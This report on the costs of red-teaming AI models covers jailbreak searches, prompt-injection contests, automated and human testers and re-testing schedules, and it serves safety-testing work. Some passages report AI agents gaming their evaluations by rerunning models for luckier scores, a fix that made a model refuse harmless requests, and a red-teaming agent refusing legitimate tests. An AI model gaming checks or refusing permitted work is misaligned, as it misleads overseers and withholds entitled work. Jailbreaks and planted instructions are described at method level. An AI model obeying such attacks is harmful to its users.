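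AISI suggests choosing the token budget with the lowest cost per success, but this could badly underestimate what a model can do. In the example, that budget is about 3 million tokens, where the agent succeeds 8% of the time, compared with 30% at 50 million. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens costs $64 for each additional success. A government trying to learn whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack would probably consider that cheap, even if someone deciding whether to automate a task might refuse to pay it.

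In real tests, attempts that succeed early stop using tokens, so costs rise more slowly than in this example and the lowest point comes at a larger budget. The results may also depend on the kind of task. AISI notes that work by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, suggests that the gains may not continue at high budgets for all software engineering tasks.

Cost per success is also a usable measure for attacks, as in FAR.AI's averages of $58 and $278. The logarithmic relation is harder to apply to attacks, because AISI gave one agent more time on a task, whereas an attacker can start many separate attempts. The power laws described earlier are better evidence for how those attempts accumulate. AISI also didn't measure whether an agent's safeguards weaken over a longer run.

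### Where each campaign spends its compute

| | GPT‑Red | FAR.AI | AISI and Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest use of compute | Training the attacker against defenders | Collecting and grading replies to many attacks | Letting the tested agent work for longer |
| Published cost | Similar to post-training recent GPT‑5 models with reinforcement learning | $58 to over $14,200 per universal jailbreak | About $10 per run for AISI, and under $1 to nearly $100 for Irregular |
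| Extra cost of testing another model | New attacks, but no new attacker | Another search | Another run of every task |

These differences affect how a tester can save money. FAR.AI could discard most combinations after a few requests because it was looking for attacks that work most of the time. Stopping early would be risky for AISI because some of its tasks take tens of millions of tokens to complete, so it would miss successes it wanted to find. OpenAI can reuse its trained attacker, but this saves money only if the attacker can still find failures in the next model.

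A cheaper target model would also reduce the three projects' costs to different degrees. If its price per token fell by half, a search like FAR.AI's would spend half as much on target replies, and the total cost of a run like AISI's would fall by almost half. OpenAI would still have to pay to train the attacker.

The published figures suggest that $10,000 would buy an outside tester either about 1,000 agent runs at AISI's average cost or two random searches the size of FAR.AI's search on Gemini. They are not enough to calculate how much of GPT‑Red's training the same amount would buy.

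## How often models can be re-tested

A red-teaming campaign's results become less reliable as the developer changes the model and attackers learn new techniques, so a tester has to decide how often to pay for another campaign.

### What makes a result expire

Suppose the shop's assistant has just resisted 3,000 attempts to get the staff code. Further training is the most obvious reason to test again, because it changes the model's weights and so can change how the model handles any request. The shop can also change the assistant without changing the weights. It might add an instruction to be generous with discounts. A refund tool would allow failures that the earlier test couldn't have found, and a looser filter on incoming messages would let previously blocked attacks reach the model.

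Even if the shop changes nothing, a newly published attack can immediately make a claim about the assistant's resistance to attackers out of date. It doesn't affect an estimate of how often the assistant leaks the code to ordinary customers, provided they keep asking the same kinds of question.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, has a similar list. Its safety chapter covers models that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. Developers who sign the Code agree to update their report on a model's risks if something has "materially undermined" their case that those risks are acceptable. Examples include further training, new tools, more computation per answer, serious incidents and better evaluation methods. A developer that deliberately makes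 such a change must complete a full risk assessment before releasing the change. The developer decides which changes are material, so a small edit to the system prompt may not count.

The Code also requires developers to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Exceptions include a model that hasn't changed and one that the developer will replace with a more capable model within a month.

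OpenAI's production models went from GPT‑5.2 or GPT‑5.3 (OpenAI's accounts differ) to GPT‑5.6 in the roughly six months it spent training early versions of GPT‑Red, an average of one new version every six to nine weeks. Naik (2026), in *Responsible AI Model Evaluations*, tested commercial models repeatedly between 10 April and 22 May and added Claude Opus 4.7 two weeks after starting. Results also go out of date between versions, because a developer can change filters and system prompts without renaming the model.

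### What a yearly budget buys

Suppose a tester has $1 million a year and a full campaign costs $25,000 per configuration. A configuration is one combination of model, instructions, tools and filters. Testing the assistant with and without the refund tool, and with and without the filter, requires four configurations, so a full round costs $100,000. She can afford ten rounds a year, or about one every five weeks.

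A developer that releases a version every six to nine weeks would use six to eight of those rounds, leaving two to four for changes between releases. If the tester also wanted to compare two sets of instructions, she would have eight configurations and could run only five rounds.

Weekly testing would require 208 campaigns a year, leaving about $4,800 for each. At the 30-turn price in the earlier example, $4,800 buys about 1,700 attempts, compared with 9,000 for $25,000. If no attempt produced a failure, the rule of three would support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.17% with 1,700 attempts, compared with 0.03% with 9,000.

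Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time she checks a configuration, 208 checks a year will produce about ten false alarms even if the model never changes. Following up each one takes another run.

If the $25,000 covers only model calls, the budget also needs to include reviewers. At the review times estimated earlier, a round of 36,000 attempts of 30 turns each would take about 300 hours of reading, so ten rounds would occupy about one and a half people full-time for a year.

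### Dividing the money

The tester can get more from the budget by running cheap tests often and expensive ones only before a release. The table shows one way to divide the $1 million among the four configurations.

| Test | Runs a year | Cost per configuration | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fixed suite on every version | 52 | $500 | $104,000 |
| Adaptive search on candidates for release | 12 | $4,000 | $192,000 |
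| Full campaign before release | 6 | $25,000 | $600,000 |
| Reserve for new attacks and repeat tests | – | – | $104,000 |

The fixed suite detects large and sudden changes. At the five-turn price, $500 buys about 3,300 attempts, enough to detect a failure rate rising from 1% to 2% but not from 0.1% to 0.2%. Saved prompts cost less per attempt because they need no attacker model. For example, sending AutoRISE's 200 prompts to another model costs $1 to $3.

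An adaptive search on one candidate costs $16,000, at $4,000 per configuration. If the search finds a serious failure, the developer can fix it before the tester spends $100,000 on a full round. The twelve searches would save more than they cost if they prevented two wasted rounds a year.

This plan depends on the number of releases. With nine a year instead of six, the full campaigns would cost $900,000, and the remaining $100,000 wouldn't cover the weekly suite.

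The European Commission's Code allows a similar division between lighter tests and full assessments. Developers who sign it agree to run lighter tests, which can be automated, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or who has access to the model, but they have to describe and justify the choice in their safety frameworks. They carry out the full assessment before release and whenever a material change undermines the previous one, and they don't have to repeat parts that still apply. In July 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test such models.

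### Whether falling prices help

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running three benchmarks, on advanced science questions, competition mathematics and software engineering, between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year, but the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year.

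The price of computation can fall while the cost of running a benchmark rises, because the best models use many more tokens. In an example from the paper, the price of computation falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, so the total cost rises tenfold. Across all the models in the dataset, the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose. Running the software engineering benchmark on some models cost thousands of dollars.

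The research organisation Epoch AI had earlier estimated that prices fell by as much as a thousandfold per year for some tasks. Gundlach and colleagues say their number is lower partly because they measured the cost of a whole benchmark instead of the price per token, which does not account for the growth in reasoning.

As prices fall, a tester can spend less on the attacker and judge by using models about as capable as last year's. But the target has to be the model that the developer wants to release. Suppose the target accounts for half the cost of a $25,000 campaign. If its cost tripled and the cost of the other models fell to a fifth, the campaign would cost $40,000 the next year, and $1 million would buy six rounds instead of ten. If the target's cost rose 18-fold, $1 million would barely cover one round.

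The higher estimate probably overstates the difficulty for chat tests, because the benchmarks contain hard problems that newer models reason about at length, whereas a refusal can be a single sentence. That estimate is more relevant to tests of agents, which may need millions of tokens to finish a task. The trends for the best models are also uncertain because the study included only five to seven such models per benchmark.

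### Delays that money doesn't remove

If every call takes ten seconds, a 30-turn adaptive attempt takes ten minutes, and 50 attempts that each learn from the last take over eight hours. The tester can pay to run searches for 200 test behaviours in parallel, but each search still takes that long.

A developer's rate limit can cause a longer delay. In the 30-turn example campaign, the target reads about 2.3 billion tokens. With a limit of 200,000 tokens a minute, that takes eight days, or 32 days for four configurations. Exempting cached text from the limit would shorten this considerably, but the developer must agree to an exemption or a higher limit.

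Testers who run open models have to compete with other users for GPUs. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) used 96 Nvidia H100 GPUs for a week in one experiment. The Center for AI Safety offers safety researchers free use of a cluster of 256 older A100 GPUs, but in April 2025 it was restricting new applications from outside. An experiment of that size would occupy more than a third of the cluster for at least a week.

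Testing before a release also has to fit between when the developer provides the model and the launch. The European Commission's Code says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of the risks and methods it covers, including time to design the tests, fix bugs and analyse the results. It also says that testers should have enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and that the same conditions apply to outside evaluators.

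Twenty business days is four weeks, about half to two-thirds of the recent interval between OpenAI's versions. If setup takes one week and reading transcripts another, only two weeks remain for the runs themselves. The 32-day campaign above would not fit, whatever the tester's budget.

Finding outside evaluators takes time too. One example of an adequate search in the Code is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If the developer started testing only after the call closed, the search and testing would take eight weeks, possibly longer than the time until the next version. A developer that releases often therefore needs standing arrangements with evaluators.

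### A fast loop of fixing and testing

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiments show how fast re-testing can be when the developer of a fix controls the model and the hardware. They built *automated alignment researchers*, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 that try to fix a safety failure by training the affected model. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already automated a similar process in *A3*.

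In the main experiment, five agents worked in parallel on one failure, such as deception, in an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the earlier results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agent then shared the score with the others and started again. Model calls cost about $4 an hour per agent and a run lasted up to 48 hours, so the agents cost at most $960 per failure, not counting GPUs.

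The agents proposed 1,601 methods for ten failures. For every failure, the method at the top of the leaderboard also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues then ran twelve agents for a week on each of two larger models, trying to fix ten failures at once. Standard benchmarks would have required 30 to 50 evaluations of every new version, so the team instead used a Petri audit of 548 conversations that scored all ten failures together. The evaluator scored 340 versions of a model with 32 billion parameters, about one every half-hour.

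That makes about 186,000 conversations. At the earlier example's price of 15 cents per five-turn conversation, they would cost around $28,000. The agents' own model calls would cost about $8,000 at $4 an hour, so re-testing could easily cost more than inventing and programming the fixes. The comparison is rough because the researchers ran part of the audit on their own hardware.

The process was also tried on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tested over 50 sets of training data. The best set raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version.

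The highest score in a long series of tests is partly luck. Each winner in the main experiment was the best of roughly 150 methods, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases its score upwards. When they audited some of the deception methods again with Petri, where lower scores are safer, the winner scored 5.7, slightly worse than the 5.4 scored by a method from the middle of the leaderboard. The agents sometimes exploited this luck. Of the 39 methods the researchers confirmed as cheating, 26 involved running the same model again in the hope of a better score.

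Frequent testing can also favor fixes that raise a model's score but cause other problems. The highest-scoring version of the 32-billion-parameter model scored 48, more than twice the score of the best acceptable version, but it refused too many harmless requests. The evaluator rejected it only because the researchers had included a separate check for such refusals.

A failure that appears only after an agent has worked for days also takes days to re-test. Chen and colleagues expect these slow tests to make progress on safety slower than progress on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

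### What each shortcut misses

The cheapest way to re-test is to replay attacks that worked before. But a tester who replayed only the old competition attacks on GPT‑5.6 would have missed every failure that GPT‑Red's new attacks produced in the same scenarios.

Replay is also unreliable for checking whether a fix worked. If an attack works 29% of the time, as AutoRISE's saved prompts did on GPT‑5.4, a single replay has a 71% chance of failing even if nothing has been fixed. It takes nine replays to bring the chance that they all fail below 5%.

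A developer who keeps using the same suite may end up training the model to pass it. Chen and colleagues tested this by scoring a team of agents on only one prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed the gap by 2% on one and widened it by 12% on the other. Using several benchmarks at once, and keeping one hidden from the developer, reduces this risk.

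Testing a random subset avoids reusing the same prompts but makes the results noisier. For each run, Naik drew 400 harmful prompts per model from a public collection of about 26,000. Over nine runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6's attack success rate varied between 2.75% and 7.25%. Naik attributes this kind of variation to the choice of prompts, and the results for other models support this. Between 12 and 14 April, the rates for all four models tested on both days fell by 3.25 to 4.5 percentage points, and two companies are unlikely to have made four models safer in that time.

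Naik's study is weak evidence about the models themselves. He published it himself and calls it a nine-week study, although its nine runs span only six weeks. A small model and a pattern-matching program graded the replies. Each run spread 400 prompts over 22 categories, or about 18 per category, so one extra failure would change a typical category's rate by more than five percentage points. But the study shows how easily a tester who draws new prompts every week could mistake sampling noise for a change in the model. Testing both versions of a model on the same prompts, plus a separate set of new ones, would help to distinguish noise from real change.

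Small subsets can also hide the side effects of a fix. To check that their agents' methods didn't damage a model's general abilities, Chen and colleagues used 200 to 300 questions from each of three benchmarks. They rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's, so a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Comparing each modified model with the original question by question would have caught smaller drops without any extra calls.

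Stopping a run early can avoid many useless submissions or miss a better result, and it is hard to know which in advance. In the week-long experiments, the agents found their best method for the 72-billion-parameter model by the third day, and 112 further submissions brought no improvement. For the 32-billion-parameter model, stopping after three days would have given a score 16% lower than the final one. Stopping a comparison at the first significant difference also raises the chance of a false finding, from 5% to about 14% if the tester checks the results five times along the way.

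The last shortcut is to carry over results from an earlier model. The European Commission's Code allows this for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through a full assessment. The new model must have no materially different risk scenarios, no higher scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks apart from minor differences, and no known changes that would materially increase the risk. The developer can then skip outside evaluation for that risk. A new flagship will rarely qualify because it is meant to be more capable than earlier models, but a smaller or cheaper version might.

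The condition about known changes is the weakest, because a developer may not know about a change until it runs the test. One of the safety-trained models described earlier became harder to attack with ordinary language but easier to attack with gradient search. When OpenAI forecast rates of misbehaviour, the previous model's rates were less accurate than simulated deployment in cases where rates had changed substantially. Carrying over old results is most dangerous in those cases.

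Later training can also undo a fix. Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the improvements found by its automated researchers would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A developer who applied such a fix early in training would therefore need to retest for the same failure after the later stages.

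## How automated testing compares with human testers

Automated testing is worth paying for if it finds failures more cheaply than human testers do, or finds some that they miss. Few studies directly test whether it does either, and most of the available data come from users who chose their own method.

### What people cost

In 2024, Ofcom found that no company had published the full cost of a red-teaming exercise, but some had released parts of it. OpenAI invited 50 experts to test GPT‑4 for 10 to 40 hours each and reportedly paid them about $100 an hour, which puts their total fees between $50,000 and $200,000. Anthropic paid its crowdworkers $15 to $20 an hour. One of Ofcom's interviewees said red teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content, which limits the benefit of paying the same people for longer.

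Contests pay human testers for results rather than by the hour. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes an early contest with $37,500 in prizes, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a later one, on AI agents, with $171,800. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition in late 2025 that CAISI helped to analyse and that had a $40,000 prize pool. In that competition, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, which works out to $0.15 in prize money per attempt and $4.63 per success.

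The price is low because most of the participants' time was unpaid. If each attempt took two minutes, they worked about 9,000 hours for less than $5 an hour. At $100 an hour, the work would have cost about $900,000, or $105 per success. The prize money also doesn't cover the platform, the calls to the target models or the design of the 41 scenarios. In the $171,800 contest, AISI supplied experts to rule on appeals against the automated judge's decisions.

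Developers still pay for human testers. The AI developer Reflection says in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the company Gray Swan has repeated its $40,000 contest several times that year. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week bug bounty with large prizes for attacks on working agents.

### What users achieved when they chose their own method

The largest observational dataset comes from Crucible, a public site run by the security company Dreadnode. Visitors try to make protected language models give up a secret, reveal hidden instructions or misuse a tool. They can type their attempts into a chat window or write a program to send them. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

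The table counts each user's work on each challenge as one case.

| Method | Cases | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | About 6,280 | 47.6% |
| Manual and automated | 187 | 63.1% |
| Automated only | 160 | 76.9% |

Cases with any automation had a combined success rate of 69.5%, about 22 percentage points above manual work. The paper's results for each challenge don't support the explanation that users automated the easier challenges. If manual users had spread their work over the challenges in the same proportions as the automated cases, their success rate would have been about 48%, almost exactly their actual rate.

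Differences between the users are harder to rule out. People who write attack programs probably know more about security than the typical visitor and are probably more determined. The median user made only 18 attempts, and 41% of users never solved anything.

The way Mulla and colleagues identified automation adds to this problem. The site didn't record which sessions were automated, so they inferred it from users' behaviour. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and two language models for less obvious cases. One language model identified 580 automated sessions and the other 881. The number of requests helped determine the label, so persistent users were more likely to count as automated, and persistence alone raises the chance of success.

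It is also unclear how many more attempts the automated sessions contained than the manual ones. The reported averages are 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. But the 868 automated sessions would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the whole dataset. If the manual average is right, the automated sessions averaged about 72 attempts.

The results on speed are even less reliable. Mulla and colleagues report median solution times of 1.5 minutes for manual work and 11.6 minutes for automated work, a factor of 7.7, but describe manual work as about 5.2 times faster. For one challenge, they write that manual users were faster, but their table shows much shorter times for automation. For another, they give a manual solution time in the text, but the table shows no manual solutions.

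Even accurate times would be hard to compare. Each time was measured from a user's first submission to the successful one, so it included nights and weekends but left out any programming done before the first submission. Mulla and colleagues also point out that nobody writes a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes. Automated work therefore includes few of the quick solutions that lower the manual median.

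Two sessions illustrate each method's strengths. On a challenge that hid a database table, a program succeeded on its 614th attempt, after trying small variations for longer than a person probably would have. On a challenge to extract a secret, a manual user succeeded on the 12th attempt by disguising the request as a game. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people find a promising approach and then use programs to try variations of it. In their data, users who combined the methods did worse than those who only automated, but many may have turned to automation only after failing by hand.

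### People and models on the same tasks

A direct comparison gives people and models the same tasks, so the users' choice of method doesn't affect the result. OpenAI did this for GPT‑Red with scenarios from the $40,000 contest. It removed the human-written attack from each scenario and had a model write a new one to attack GPT‑5.1.

GPT‑5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, succeeded about as often as the human contestants when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. The contestants had more feedback, because they could see how an agent responded before submitting an attack. When GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑Red could practise on the target, both beat the contestants, GPT‑Red by a larger margin.

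GPT‑Red had some advantages over the contestants. It had trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models, possibly including GPT‑5.1 or close relatives. The contestants spread their effort over 13 models whose names they couldn't see, and many had little experience. The comparison covers only success rates, not the compute OpenAI used to train GPT‑Red. A developer that already has such an attacker can use it cheaply, but the result doesn't show that building one costs less than running contests.

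OpenAI cautions that GPT‑Red isn't better than people at everything, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it did not consider. This test couldn't measure that ability because GPT‑Red only had to write the text of each attack. The contest's organisers had already chosen the agent's task, where the attacker could place text and which harmful action counted as a success.

People outperformed an automated search in an earlier contest. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, invited more than 500 participants to attack models protected by recently published defences, with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time, even though they had to meet a stricter definition of success.

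The human testers' result is collective, meaning that a defence counts as broken if any one of them succeeds. If each of 500 people had an independent 1% chance of breaking a defence, there would be a 99% chance that at least one succeeded. The result is therefore weak evidence of how one hired tester would compare with the search. It is more relevant to a public product, which thousands of people may attack and which fails if any of them succeeds.

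The two studies don't contradict each other. Nasr and colleagues compared a whole crowd with a search in which a general-purpose model suggested changes. Nine months later, OpenAI compared average success rates and used a specially trained attacker. Together, the studies suggest that the best automated attackers now write better attacks than the average contestant, but not that a model can replace a crowd.

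### One operator in three hours

Dreadnode has also tested how much one person can do with an automated system. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), an operator described the goals in plain language, and an agent chose the attacks, ran them and wrote up the results. In about three hours, the agent ran 674 attacks on Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, covering 68 goals and using 7,727 trials. At $100 an hour, the operator's time would have cost about $0.45 per attack, excluding the cost of model calls.

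The paper's headline success rate is 85%, but its breakdown lists only 401 full jailbreaks (59.5%) and 20 partial ones. The other 253 attacks ended in refusals. The 85% matches the 573 "findings" divided by the 674 attacks, so at least 152 findings must be attacks that the target refused. Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged the replies. The software lets people correct its verdicts because model judges can overestimate severity.

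The case also doesn't establish the claim in the paper's subtitle that the agent reduces the work "from weeks to hours". Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's, and say a full assessment would take days. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* adds that Llama Scout is a mid-size model from April 2025, so the success rate is weak evidence about current leading models. A harder target would need more attempts and produce fewer successes per hour.

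Checking the results could also take far longer than the run itself. At five minutes each, the 573 findings would take 48 hours to check, 16 times as long as the run.

### Experts with an automated assistant

Testers can combine automated and human testing. ARES, a tool from the British AI company Faculty, generates opening questions, talks with the target and scores the conversations for risk. It bases the next batch of questions on those that led to the highest-scoring conversations. An expert can take over any conversation at any point and continue it by hand.

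*Beyond manual red teaming* (Clarke, 2026) describes a trial in which seven biology experts from the research organisation SecureBio tested two open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B. They used ARES in one session and an ordinary chat window in the other. Faculty varied the order so that practice would not favour either method. The experts produced hundreds of conversations with ARES. When they worked by hand, the median was five conversations per session, although some ran to 50 messages.

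Risk scores were generally higher with ARES, but not all of the differences were statistically significant. The most consistent increase was in how willing the models were to help with harmful goals. The higher scores may come partly from the number of conversations alone, since the worst of 200 will usually look worse than the worst of five even if the questioning is no better. Clarke accepts that the evaluation set-up may also have affected the scores. The trial was small, and Faculty ran it on its own product.

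The experts had mixed trust in the automated scores and still preferred manual conversations for creative or highly contextual work, which affects how much time ARES saves. According to Clarke, an expert on some projects has as little as ten hours to cover a whole field of misuse. Reading 200 five-turn conversations of about 1,900 words each would take about 25 hours at 250 words a minute, so an expert with ten hours would have to rely on the scores to choose which ones to read. If the scores are wrong, the expert may never see the most dangerous conversations.

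### When automation pays for itself

Automation usually has a high set-up cost and a low cost per test, while manual testing is the other way round. The number of tests at which the two cost the same is

break-even = set-up cost / (manual cost per test − automated cost per test)

If automated testing costs $20,000 to set up and $1 per test, and a manual test costs $25, the break-even point is 20,000 / (25 − 1), or about 830 tests. The $25 would pay for 15 minutes of an expert's time at $100 an hour. The table shows how the break-even point changes with other assumptions.

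| Case | Set-up | Manual test | Automated test | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $20,000 | $25 | $1 | 830 tests |
| Crowdworker at $20 an hour replaces the expert | $20,000 | $5 | $1 | 5,000 tests |
| Expert spends five minutes checking each automated result | $20,000 | $25 | $9.33 | 1,280 tests |
| Set-up takes 143 person-days at $100 an hour | $114,400 | $25 | $1 | 4,770 tests |
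| Contest that pays only prize money | $20,000 | $0.15 | $1 | Never |

The 143 person-days are Ofcom's estimate for its hypothetical exercise, all counted here as set-up time at eight hours a day. That exercise used 10,000 prompts, so automation would still have recovered its set-up cost. The last row leaves out the cost of running the contest, but it shows that automation isn't always the cheaper way to collect attempts.

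The formula works well when both methods do the same job, such as sending a fixed list of prompts to each new version of a model. Nobody would pay an expert to paste in 3,000 saved prompts every week. It fails when a manual test and an automated one have different chances of finding something new. In that case, the tester should compare the cost of each new, confirmed failure:

break-even = set-up cost / (manual cost per test / manual discovery rate − automated cost per test / automated discovery rate)

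The discovery rate is the share of tests that reveal a previously unknown failure. Suppose one in five manual tests reveals one, at a cost of $125 per discovery. If one in 50 automated tests does, each discovery costs $50, and automation breaks even after about 267 discoveries. That takes over 13,000 automated tests, 16 times the original estimate. If only one in 200 does, each discovery costs $200, and manual testing is cheaper at any scale.

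These rates also change during a campaign, because an automated attacker tends to return to the same ideas. In the $40,000 contest, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, with no sign of slowing over the main two weeks. But Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so some of the later successes may be slight variations of earlier ones. A tester comparing the methods would need to group similar attacks before calculating either discovery rate.

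If the automated attacker can't find a certain class of failure, running more tests won't help. For example, testing the shop's assistant with 100,000 emails that contain planted instructions won't reveal that a photograph of a receipt can fool it.

### Which tasks still need people

People still have to decide what to test. In the contest, the organisers worked with AISI and several developers to choose the agents, their tasks and the harmful actions. They also gave attackers more information than real attackers would usually have, including the conversation so far and the exact action to aim for. An automated attacker's high score on these scenarios doesn't show whether the scenarios resemble the attacks that users will face.

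Some attacks also remain difficult to automate. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who co-wrote the Llama Scout paper, told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends heavily on context, and new kinds of systems with little history of attacks. His claim is more credible because he was admitting limits in his own company's product, but he had no formal comparison to support it.

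Refusals are a problem in automated testing, as they are in dataset generation. Dheekonda has seen the agent refuse to set up legitimate tests, particularly on subjects like self-harm and biological weapons. A human expert can write questions the agent refuses to write, and can tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous.

Hiring more people doesn't necessarily provide these skills. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the contest's results. A tester with a budget for 100 hours of human work may therefore do better to hire a few people who have found new attacks before than a large group of beginners, because a model can now write the beginners' simpler attempts for much less money.
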